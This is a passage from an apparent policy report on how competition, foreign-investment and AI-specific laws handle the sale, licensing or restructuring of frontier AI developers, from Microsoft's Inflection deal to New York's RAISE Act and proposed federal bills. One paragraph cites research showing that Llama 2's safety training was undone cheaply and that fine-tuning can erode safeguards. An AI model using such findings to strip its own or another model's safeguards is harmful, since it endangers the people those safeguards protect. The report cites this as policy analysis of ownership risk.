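CFIUS has no role when the buyer is American, unless foreign investors back it. It also usually has no authority over a foreign company that only takes a non-exclusive licence to a model, since the company has not acquired a business. In 2018, Congress considered bringing some technology licences under CFIUS but left them to export controls. The Commerce Department has since announced the end of the only export rule written for model weights.

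### Britain's screening law

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, anyone acquiring control of a company working in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must first get the government's approval. Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* points out that there is no minimum turnover, so the rule covers a start-up with no sales. It also covers a foreign company that does the relevant work in Britain. The usual trigger is a holding of more than 25% of the shares or votes. An acquisition completed without approval is void, according to UK Government guidance.

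This compulsory notice applies to acquisitions of companies, not assets. A buyer that acquired the model weights but not the company would not have to give notice, though the government could call the deal in for review.

The test for calling in an asset deal is broad. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, a deal meets it if someone gains the ability to use an asset, or to control its use, to a greater extent than before. A non-exclusive licence of a model's weights could meet that test. The first deal the government blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology.

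The government can call in a deal that nobody notified for up to five years afterwards, provided it acts within six months of learning about it. Mayer Brown's *From Classified Materials To Classified Adverts* (2026) describes a recent example. A subsidiary of the Chinese company 58.com bought the classified adverts website Gumtree in September 2024. In October 2026 the government approved the purchase on condition that Gumtree keep its existing data protections and set up a data security committee. A similar delay after the sale of an AI developer could leave its data and models for two years with an owner who might be a security risk.

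Few deals get that far. The government received 1,324 notifications in 2025/26 and called in 60 deals. It issued nine final orders, eight conditional approvals and one prohibition. The government cleared 95.6% of reviewed notifications without further action, according to Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026).

Ministers plan two sets of changes. The first would narrow the definition of the AI sector to firms that develop or modify advanced AI, so a company using an off-the-shelf system would no longer have to notify when it changed hands. This should not affect frontier developers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, the current definition applies until new legislation comes into force.

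The second set is more relevant to restructuring. At present, appointing a liquidator can require approval, as can reorganising a corporate group, even if the ultimate owner stays the same. The government has promised exemptions for both. Travers Smith notes that the existing insolvency exemption covers only administrators, while the new one would cover all insolvency practitioners. Neither exemption was law when Mondaq reviewed the Act in late 2026.

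The insolvency change seems harmless. It would spare the liquidator from notifying the appointment, but a buyer of the company would still need approval. The exemption for reorganisations could matter more if a group moved its models from a subsidiary with strict safety rules to one without them.

### Competition and security, but not safety

| Review | Must the parties notify? | Ground for objecting | Power to stop the deal |
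|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | Yes, above the thresholds | Less competition | The agencies normally need a court order |
| CFIUS | Only for some foreign investments | National security | The president can prohibit it |
| British merger review | No | Less competition | The regulator can prohibit it |
| National Security and Investment Act | Yes, for control of companies in 17 sectors | National security | A minister can prohibit it |

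None of these laws lets the authority object because a buyer might be careless with a powerful model. National security review comes closer, since a model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is plainly a security matter, but CFIUS could not use that argument against a careless American buyer with no foreign backers. A competition authority could consider safety if rivals competed on it, as hospitals compete on quality of care, but it would have to show that the deal reduced that competition. A reckless buyer with no existing AI business would be hard to stop on this ground, because its purchase would remove no competitor.

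British merger law may offer a way round this. A minister can intervene on certain public-interest grounds and, with Parliament's approval, add new ones. Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026) describes how the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, used this power as a threat when Paramount proposed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. In June she announced that she was minded to intervene and was willing to create a new ground covering streaming. The parties gave her legally binding commitments on news independence and British programmes, and in August she dropped the matter. A minister worried about the sale of an AI developer could try threatening to add safety as a ground, though the deal would first have to qualify as a merger.

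### What Microsoft took from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022. The company trained its own models and ran a free chatbot called Pi, designed to show emotional intelligence. Microsoft, already an investor, announced on 19 March 2024 that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan.

The full arrangement, set out in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, had five parts:

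1. Inflection and its shareholders agreed not to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff. Microsoft's job offers depended on this waiver.
2. Almost the whole team accepted jobs at Microsoft, where Suleyman became head of a new consumer AI division.
3. Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, including everything relevant to developing models and chatbots.
4. It enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed limits on how Inflection could use the money.
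5. It agreed to lend some of the engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

The published decision leaves out the prices. The American Action Forum puts the licence at $620 million and the waiver at $30 million, and says Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Inflection kept Pi and its intellectual property, and turned to selling AI to businesses. At first it still needed its former engineers on loan, which suggests that much of its capability had moved with them.

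### Why the CMA treated a hiring as a merger

The CMA can review a deal if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct and the combined business is large enough. An enterprise means the activities of a business, or part of them, so a buyer can acquire one without acquiring a company.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets" that any employer might find on the open market. It said each employee had decided individually whether to accept its offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone. According to Microsoft, the former Inflection staff were working on its own chatbot, Copilot, and the licence was only meant to prevent them from being sued for using what they knew.

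The CMA looked at the substance instead. It reasoned that AI technology dates so quickly that the team developing it is the core of the business, and that acquiring such a team could be enough by itself. Microsoft had also obtained the licence, which let the team continue much of the work it had planned at Inflection. Recruiting the same number of engineers one by one would not have given Microsoft a group with shared projects, know-how and ways of working. The offers were not conditional on one another, but this did not change the CMA's view because nearly everyone had moved.

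Inflection's turnover was too low to meet the size test, so the CMA used the test's alternative measure, which requires that the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some service in Britain and that the deal increase that share. The CMA measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It counted visits to OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the basis that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since first investing in 2019. Without those visits, the combined share might well have been below 25%. With them, it was 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed 0–5%.

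The CMA found that it had jurisdiction, then cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. Pi had very few British users and had not managed to gain more or keep those it had. Rivals saw little threat in its emotional intelligence and could copy the features if customers came to value them. Inflection's plans to supply models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had tried its models saw any advantage in them over established suppliers' models.

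This seems right as competition analysis. But the legal question did not depend on whether Inflection's White House commitments survived the move, so the review could do little for safety.

The review also came late. Companies do not have to notify mergers in Britain, and the CMA's monitoring staff identified this one. The formal investigation began on 16 July, almost four months after the announcement. The statutory clock had stopped for about a month in May and June because the parties had failed to answer information requests as required. By the time of the decision, the team had been at Microsoft for over five months. An order to separate the businesses could not have made the engineers forget what they knew or forced them to return.

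### How the European review ended

The European Commission (2024) also concluded that the deal was a merger (a "concentration" in its terms), because it transferred Inflection's position in the markets for models and chatbots to Microsoft. But the companies' turnover was too low for the Commission to review the deal directly, so it invited member states to refer it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, and seven did. The Commission had been using Article 22 to examine deals too small for the national authorities to review.

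On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail that a country could not refer a deal to the European Commission if it had no power to review the deal itself. The seven countries that had asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with the AI developer Inflection then withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the procedure without a decision.

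The Netherlands was one of the seven. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, its competition authority, ACM, asked for a "call-in power" over deals below the normal thresholds. This would let ACM examine small acquisitions that looked harmful, and also refer them to the Commission, without requiring notice of every small acquisition.

Germany came closest to having the necessary law. It can review a deal worth more than €400 million even if the target has little revenue, provided the target has substantial operations in the country. The Bundeskartellamt found in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection and that the price exceeded the threshold. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users, so that review ended as well.

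Three authorities had called the deal a merger despite its form, but only Britain's could rule on it. The FTC opened its own inquiry in June 2024, which was still pending when Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* appeared after the German decision.

### Google, Meta and Nvidia

Other large technology companies made similar deals. In 2024, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which later went bankrupt, and obtained a non-exclusive licence from the company. The newsletter VC Signals puts the price of the deal at $2.7 billion.

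In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and bought a large minority stake in the company, reportedly 49% without voting rights. The lack of voting rights matters because US premerger rules cover purchases of voting shares. LexisNexis gives the price as $15 billion, while other reports put it closer to $14 billion.

On Christmas Eve 2025, Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's chief executive and chief operating officer. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* puts the price at $17 billion, while Shannon (2026), in *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech*, puts it at $20 billion. Groq's last valuation before the deal was about $7 billion. Few companies would pay more than twice a business's valuation for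 a licence that the business could also sell to competitors, so Nvidia presumably thought it was getting most of what made Groq valuable.

| Deal | Reported price | Form | US premerger filing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | $650 million | Non-exclusive licence; almost all staff | None known | Britain cleared it; the EU and German reviews ended without a ruling on competition |
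| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive licence; founders and some staff | None known | The Justice Department was reported to be examining it in 2025 |
| Meta and Scale AI, 2025 | $14–15 billion | Minority stake, reportedly without votes; chief executive | Not needed for non-voting shares | No known challenge |
| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | $17–20 billion | Non-exclusive licence; senior executives | None known | Justice Department investigation |

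All four prices exceed the threshold above which an ordinary acquisition always needs a filing unless it is exempt. The parties can avoid filing because the US statute applies to acquisitions of "assets or stock". The FTC treats an exclusive patent licence as an asset because it shuts out even the owner, but a non-exclusive licence is not one, because the owner can still use the technology and license it again. Employees are not assets either, so both the licence and the hiring fall outside the rule, even if the buyer would not have wanted one without the other.

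The distinction between exclusive and non-exclusive licences suits patents, whose value comes from excluding others. It works poorly for model weights, because a buyer with a non-exclusive copy can run and modify the model just as well as an exclusive licensee. A non-exclusive licence is arguably worse for safety, since it leaves two companies with the weights instead of one.

### When the owner stays the same

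A company can also change hands without changing its ultimate owner. Elon Musk has done this twice with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. On 28 March 2025 he announced that xAI had acquired X, the social network, in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, announced that it had acquired xAI in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

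Both deals were far above the premerger filing thresholds, but the rules exempt deals between companies that the same person controls. Controlling a corporation normally means holding at least half the votes for its directors. Musk holds a large majority of the votes at SpaceX. If he held at least half at xAI and X, neither deal needed a filing. If he did not, the parties should have filed and waited 30 days unless the agencies let them close sooner. He announced both deals as already done, which is consistent with the exemption, but the companies could have filed beforehand without announcing it.

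The companies had to file merger papers with the state where they were registered, but a state registry only checks that such papers are complete, not whether the merger is a good idea. Britain's current screening law could have required approval if xAI was developing AI there, since it still covers reorganisations under one owner. The planned exemption would remove that requirement. CFIUS would have had an interest only if xAI's foreign investors, which included Gulf state funds, gained control or special rights at SpaceX.

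The exemption makes sense for competition law, because two companies with one controller were not independent rivals to begin with. But a merger between them can still affect AI safety. xAI was a stand-alone developer before it joined a group with a social network, whose posts it could train on, and then with a major defence contractor. Each step could change who oversaw the safety staff, which debts the business had to support and which company's policies applied. Musk could have made many of these changes without a merger, but a merger is a natural time for an authority to ask about them.

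xAI gave up its public-benefit status before either merger. Musk set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024, and that the company formed by the merger with X did not adopt it. OpenAI's lawyers were apparently unaware of this when they described xAI as a public benefit corporation in May 2025. Ending the status requires a shareholder vote and a filing with the state but no official's consent, and the public may not notice for more than a year.

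Control can also shift gradually, through a series of investments and contracts. The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. On 5 March 2025, after 15 months, it decided that the partnership did not qualify for merger review (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). It accepted that Microsoft had gained influence in 2019 but did not find that this had since grown into control.

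### Attempts to close the gap

American authorities started to pay more attention to these deals in 2025. In May of that year, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid merger review. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine such deals "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" the review process.

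The FTC may not need a new law to act. Its rules already require it to disregard any device that parties use for the purpose of avoiding a filing. This rule is hard to apply because the parties usually have other reasons for the form they chose. Ferguson asked when a mass hiring amounts to an acquisition of assets, according to Mintz (2026), and the FTC has not yet given a general answer. The agencies can also challenge a deal that did not need a filing if it harms competition, as a Mondaq article on the FTC's plans points out, but they have to find out about it some other way.

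In February, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal pressed the FTC and the Justice Department to stop companies from avoiding the usual reviews. Their letter, summarised by Warren's office (2026), covered the deals with Scale and Groq, among others.

The Groq investigation could be the first real test. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* cites two people with knowledge of the inquiry, who described a formal demand for information and a possible fine. They thought the department would probably not require Nvidia to undo the deal, and stressed that it might find no wrongdoing.

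A fine for failing to file would hardly deter Nvidia. Early in 2026, Bracewell put the maximum penalty at $53,088 a day and expected it to rise. At that rate, a year-long violation would cost about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of the lower reported price. A ruling that the deal should have been filed would matter much more, because other buyers' lawyers would then have to advise their clients to file and wait.

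In Germany, Andreas Mundt, the head of the competition authority, has proposed lowering the deal-value threshold from €400 million to €300 million. Noerr reports that he would also count a target's potential or future business in Germany. This second change would have helped with Inflection, but Noerr warns that it would make the test harder for companies to predict.

### The defence of these deals

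The buyers' best argument is that employees should be free to change jobs. Engineers may leave a struggling company for a better job, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Microsoft told the CMA that such hiring was an important part of a free labour market. Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, defended the Groq deal by citing the rights of inventors and workers "to pursue their dreams". A rule that treated every group hire as a merger could trap people in failing companies and would give their employer a way to block their departure.

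Investors also have a reasonable argument for these deals. Inflection was struggling to keep up with the leading developers, and its shareholders might have recovered much less in an insolvency. People are more willing to invest in challengers if they can expect to get something back when one fails. Without that prospect, small start-ups would find it even harder to compete with the companies that now hire their staff.

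Avoiding review also saves time. A second request can hold up an ordinary acquisition for many months, during which researchers leave and models fall behind. Stocktwits' *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups* reports that Ferguson blames the previous administration's aggressive enforcement for pushing companies towards these workarounds. If he is right, faster reviews might persuade some buyers to return to ordinary acquisitions.

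Critics answer that the deals leave behind companies that are independent only on paper. Shannon calls Groq a "legally independent husk". That seems too strong, because Groq still sells cloud computing and said in August 2026 that it was raising $350 million, partly from Nvidia. But Nvidia's funding does little to make Groq a more independent competitor.

The defence works best for a company like Inflection, which had few users and poor prospects, and is weaker for Groq, which was not obviously failing. It is also a better argument for letting people change jobs than for keeping the deal from the authorities. Microsoft negotiated a written waiver, licence, line of credit and support contract with Inflection before announcing anything. It could have sent copies to a regulator without preventing any engineer from changing jobs, though a compulsory wait might have led some to go elsewhere.

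## What AI statutes say about changes of ownership

Merger and investment laws cover companies of every kind, while the new AI statutes apply specifically to frontier developers. That makes the AI statutes a natural place for a rule about who may own a powerful model, but so far they mostly regulate how developers test, secure and release their models. New York has the most direct rule on a change of owner, and it requires only a filing.

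### New York's disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (General Business Law section 1428, in New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

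The developer files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially.

A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI is still private, so it would have to list its Foundation, and a new investor with a 6% stake would probably count as a material change. At Anthropic, which has gone public, an investor could build up a 30% stake without appearing on the list. Anthropic might not have to name anyone, because its founders' voting majority comes from shares with no economic rights, and section 1428 does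 not specify whether such votes are an ownership "interest".

Federal securities law partly fills the gap left by the 50% threshold, because it already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves. But New York's office would have to look for that information itself.

Section 1428 does not require advance notice. A developer that renewed its statement on the day it sold a model would apparently comply, even if the buyer already had the weights. The office does not hold a hearing on the sale and cannot refuse it. Section 1428 provides for a hearing only before the office imposes a penalty, and that hearing protects the developer.

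A developer that operates without a current statement, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The state attorney general can seek larger penalties. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and lists failure to file the disclosure statement as a violation.

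The office could improve the duty through its own rules. Wiley notes that the office may add reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency, and section 1428 lets it decide what else the statement must contain. It could reasonably ask who will hold copies of the weights after a sale and how the buyer will protect them. A rule requiring 30 days' notice might also be within its powers. A rule letting it reject a buyer would be much harder to defend, because the power to require reports does not include the power to stop deals. The department does have that stronger power over the banks and cryptocurrency businesses it licenses, which need its approval for changes of control.

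### Deals and buyers that New York may miss

The renewal duty applies when the model changes owner, but some deals give a new party control of the model without changing who owns it.

| Deal | Does the developer have to renew its New York statement? |
|---|---|
| Sale of the model itself | Yes |
| Sale of 6% of a privately held developer | Probably, as a material change |
| Sale of 30% of a publicly traded developer | Apparently not |
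| Non-exclusive licence of the weights | Apparently not |
| Most of the staff leave for a competitor | No |

Deals like Microsoft's with Inflection could therefore escape this rule as well as American merger review.

A more serious problem is that the buyer may not be a "frontier developer". New York defines one as a person who has trained a frontier model, and an investment firm that bought finished weights through a new company would not have trained anything. The new company would also have no prior-year revenue of its own, although its affiliates' revenue would count. Such a buyer might not have to file a statement or publish a safety framework. A large technology company that already trains frontier models would have to do both, even though officials are likely to know more about it already.

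The buyer might come under the law later if it kept training the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the computing total includes the original training run and any later modifications. The state could argue that a buyer who fine-tuned the model had trained a frontier model, even if the fine-tuning used little computing power. The buyer could answer that the seller had done nearly all the training.

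Under the revenue test, a developer whose sales fell below $500 million would also stop being "large" the following year, when it might be looking for a buyer.

### California's framework rules and AB 501

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement, according to Morrison Foerster. Both states require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and both prescribe the same contents for it.

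The form of a sale determines whether the developer's framework still applies. If a buyer acquires the developer's shares, the developer still exists and must keep following its framework. The new owner can have the developer rewrite the framework, as long as the developer publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. If a buyer acquires only the model, it does not inherit the seller's framework. A buyer that is itself a large frontier developer must cover the model under its own framework, which may be weaker. Other buyers may not need a framework at all.

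The other duties do not fill this gap. A framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, which does not cover a sale the board has approved. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model, so a new owner that kept offering the model unchanged would not have to publish another.

California briefly considered a rule about ownership itself. Assembly Bill 501, introduced by Assemblymember Diane Papan in 2025, became a proposal to restrain AI nonprofits from converting into businesses. OpenAI was then still planning to end its nonprofit's control. That spring, an amendment removed the AI provisions and turned AB 501 into a bill about aircraft liens. California lawmakers can replace a bill's entire text this way without stating a reason in the new text.

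A statute could have given Attorney General Rob Bonta a firmer legal basis for his review of OpenAI, and for his rights over its later deals, than general charity law and a negotiated agreement did. But a law limited to nonprofits would not have covered most frontier developers.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create a national version of New York's disclosure duty. Large developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, using the same 5% and 50% ownership lists. They would renew their registration each year, and by the date a frontier model changed owner. The penalty for not having a current statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

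The bill's test for a large developer would also work better for a company in decline. It requires more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, so a developer that had spent heavily would stay covered for some time after its sales collapsed.

The bill contains no bankruptcy provisions and does not let any official refuse a transfer to an unsuitable buyer. Some of its other provisions could still affect a sale.

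One is its definition of "deploy", which includes making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying". Delivering the weights to a buyer or licensee would probably qualify. If the model was new, or if the delivery counted as a substantial modification, the developer would have to publish a transparency report before or at the time of delivery. This requirement could apply to a licence that the ownership rule doesn't cover. But the report would describe the model and its risks, not the company receiving it. The definition also excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and many AI companies taking a licence would try to use that exception.

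The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment of a developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months. An independent organisation licensed by the government would carry it out. One purpose is to monitor significant changes in risk, so the loss of a security team during a merger could justify an order. The assessment would give officials better information about the deal but would not stop it.

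The strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violating either order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

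Because an order could apply to "particular persons", the Secretary could use one to forbid delivery of the weights to a specific buyer. The order would also bind the developer's successors and assigns, and would normally cover modified versions of the model. In a bankruptcy, this wording would help the government argue that a "free and clear" sale had not removed the order's restrictions. No other duty in the bill expressly passes to a model's new owner.

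The timing of an order would matter, though, because the Secretary can issue one only to a frontier developer, which the bill, like New York's law, defines as a company that has trained a frontier model. An order served on the seller before closing would bind a buyer that had never trained such a model. If the Secretary waited until after the sale, that buyer could argue that it was not a developer and had no order to inherit. The danger would also have to be imminent, so the Secretary might not be able to issue an order against a buyer with poor security but no record of harm.

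### What the July bill would do to state law

The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause was aimed at.

New York's ownership lists do not obviously belong to any of these areas. But the bill's definition of auditing covers some requirements to obtain "registration" or "other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model, if they relate to reducing catastrophic risk. A developer could cite those words to challenge section 1428, and could more easily cite them against a future state law that allowed a model to operate only if its buyer was approved.

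The clause also protects any company that "owns" an AI model from the state obligations it bars, while most of the FRONTIER Act's duties fall on companies that have trained one. A company that buys finished weights could therefore avoid most of the federal duties and still use the federal law to resist state ones. General laws that do not target AI developers would remain in force, so the attorneys general would probably keep their powers over charities, including the OpenAI Foundation.

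Trahan has since moved away from this approach. According to a 19 November summary reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the revised bill would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal one and displace only weaker ones. The other reported changes concern safety incidents and AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not signed on to the revisions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill passes in that form, a state could still adopt a stricter rule on changes of ownership.

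### Approving a model and approving its owner

Two newer proposals would give the government more control over models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft first outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

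Approving a model's release is different from approving its owner. Suppose an agency approves a model partly because the developer keeps the weights on well-guarded servers and blocks requests for help with weapons. If the developer later sells the model to a company with weak security, an approval tied only to the model could remain valid even though one of the reasons for it no longer holds. A review of the new owner would cover its security, staff and finances, as nuclear regulators' reviews do when a reactor's licence passes to another company.

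Release approval could give a regulator some control over a sale if the agency attached security conditions and the approval lapsed when the model changed owners. It would be least useful for a model the developer had never released, because the sale could take place without any release to approve. The SAFE AI draft handles this case better because its tests also cover internal use. Evaluators already working inside the company might hear of a planned sale, or notice that safety staff were leaving, well before an outside agency did.

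None of this would help with a sale in the near future. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

A change of owner could take an AI system outside the scope of one proposed law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of very expensive AI systems. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would cover a system offered to others only if the operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. A company that had just bought the system would have earned nothing from it, so on a literal reading the act might not apply during the company's first year of ownership.

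Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework and not yet a bill, comes closer to regulating owners because it would license the company. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need reapproval every ten years.

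Jayapal modelled the system on the supervision of national banks, where the Change in Bank Control Act supplements the charter with rules on buyers. An AI charter would need similar rules, or an unsuitable buyer could acquire a chartered company and run it until the next reapproval.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is broadly the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training computation reaches a set level. Selling the model does not change that computation, so it does not trigger the duty again.

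The EU AI Act does not require the European Commission's consent for the sale of a general-purpose model or the company that owns it. If a buyer acquires the provider's shares, the provider keeps its duties. If the buyer acquires only the model and offers it in Europe under its own name, the Commission would probably treat the buyer as the new provider. The buyer might object that it neither developed the model nor had someone else develop it.

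Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act, but signing it is voluntary. A buyer that had not signed would not take on the seller's commitments by acquiring the model. If the buyer counted as a provider, it would still have to comply with the Act by other means, and the Commission could demand that it restrict or withdraw a model that posed a serious risk. The EU therefore has more power than New York over a careless new owner, but only once that owner offers the model on the European market.

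## What a right for AI developers could contain, and the case for and against

None of these AI laws lets an authority examine a new owner before that owner receives a model. A legislature adding such a power would have to decide which deals it covers, who holds it, how long a review can last and on what grounds the authority can object.

The closest published proposal concerns defence contractors. Private equity firms bought more than 1,500 of them between 2000 and 2022, mostly with borrowed money secured on the contractors' own assets. *Bankruptcy as a National Security Risk* (Wu, 2026) proposes that the government review such buyouts before they close, much as it reviews mergers, to see whether they would leave the contractor with too much debt. It also proposes requiring the government's consent before a defence contract passes to a new owner in a takeover.

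A regulator's right to take part in the restructuring or sale of an AI developer would have to address other dangers. The options below adapt rules from charity law, bankruptcy, licensing and merger review. Options with no named proponent are this report's own.

### Reasons for a separate right

The main argument for such a right is that a careless sale can hurt people who have no part in it. Trout warns that a developer may be unable to compensate them. This is most likely with a small company set up to buy a failed developer's model, and such a company would have little to lose if the model did great harm.

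A second argument is that nobody can reliably recall a copy of the weights, and a new owner can cheaply weaken the model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. It also cites a study that found that training a model on even harmless data can weaken its safeguards. A buyer without safety staff might therefore damage them by accident, for instance while adapting the model to answer customers' questions.

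Against this, the Schneier on Security essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that frontier models lose their value within months and that free competitors are only a few months behind. If so, keeping a model from a careless buyer gains only a little time. The delay would matter most for a model with dangerous abilities that no public model yet had.

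The third argument is that safety commitments can disappear when a model changes owners, but a developer can also drop them without a sale. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, found that Anthropic had removed a commitment to delete model weights in some security situations. Anthropic announced that it was moving away from hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention this one. A right that applied only to sales would not have covered the change. Such a right would be more useful where the seller's duties came from a statute or a signed agreement, because the authority could then ask the buyer to accept the same duties.

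### The main options

| Choice | Smallest change | Intermediate | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals covered | Changes of control | Also sales and licences that deliver the weights | Also mass hiring |
| Who holds the right | State attorneys general | An office in the Commerce Department | An independent commission |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Information owed | The buyer's owners and the terms | Also security plans and staffing | Also anything the authority demands |
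| Test | None | Whether the buyer can keep the model safe | The public interest |
| Power | To comment | To impose conditions | To refuse |
| Appeal by the authority | None | Yes, if it obtains a stay | Yes, with an automatic short stay |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The parties, up to a cap | All large developers, through a levy |
| Duties on the buyer | Only those in existing law | Conditions in the sale order | A statute that binds every holder of the weights |

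A drafter could mix the columns, for example by requiring consent to a sale of the weights but only notice of mass hiring.

### Which deals to cover

A rule limited to changes of control would not cover licensing a copy of a model, which is the simplest way to hand it over. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, a company that has licensed weights protected as a trade secret can probably keep using them even if the owner goes bankrupt and rejects the licence. A failing developer could therefore license its best model a month before filing for bankruptcy, and the judge supervising a later sale might be unable to take the copy back.

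The rule should cover any deal that gives another party a usable copy of a model's weights, whether the parties call it a sale, a licence or a loan. It would need an exception for ordinary hosting, because developers constantly copy weights to data centres they rent. The exception could apply as long as the developer alone controlled access.

The right would also need to cover mergers and internal reorganisations expressly. Wu describes how federal law restricts the transfer of defence contracts but exempts mergers of whole companies, an exception private equity firms have used to avoid asking for consent. A developer could likewise move its model weights to a subsidiary in another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a laboratory facing an order to stop could restructure or move its work out of reach.

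For mass hiring, requiring notice is probably enough. The requirement could apply when a single company hires a third of a developer's technical staff, or most of its security team, within 90 days. The authority could then check whether the remaining staff can still protect the weights. Making employees wait for permission would interfere with their freedom to change jobs, and they could resign anyway.

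Companies would object that they already file for merger review and sometimes for foreign-investment review. The overlap is fairly small, because neither review assesses whether an American buyer can run a model safely. To limit the extra work, the parties could add a safety annex to their merger filing, and the merger and safety reviews could run at the same time. The statute would have to let the agencies share the filing, since merger papers are confidential. If the foreign-investment committee had already imposed adequate security terms, the AI authority could adopt them.

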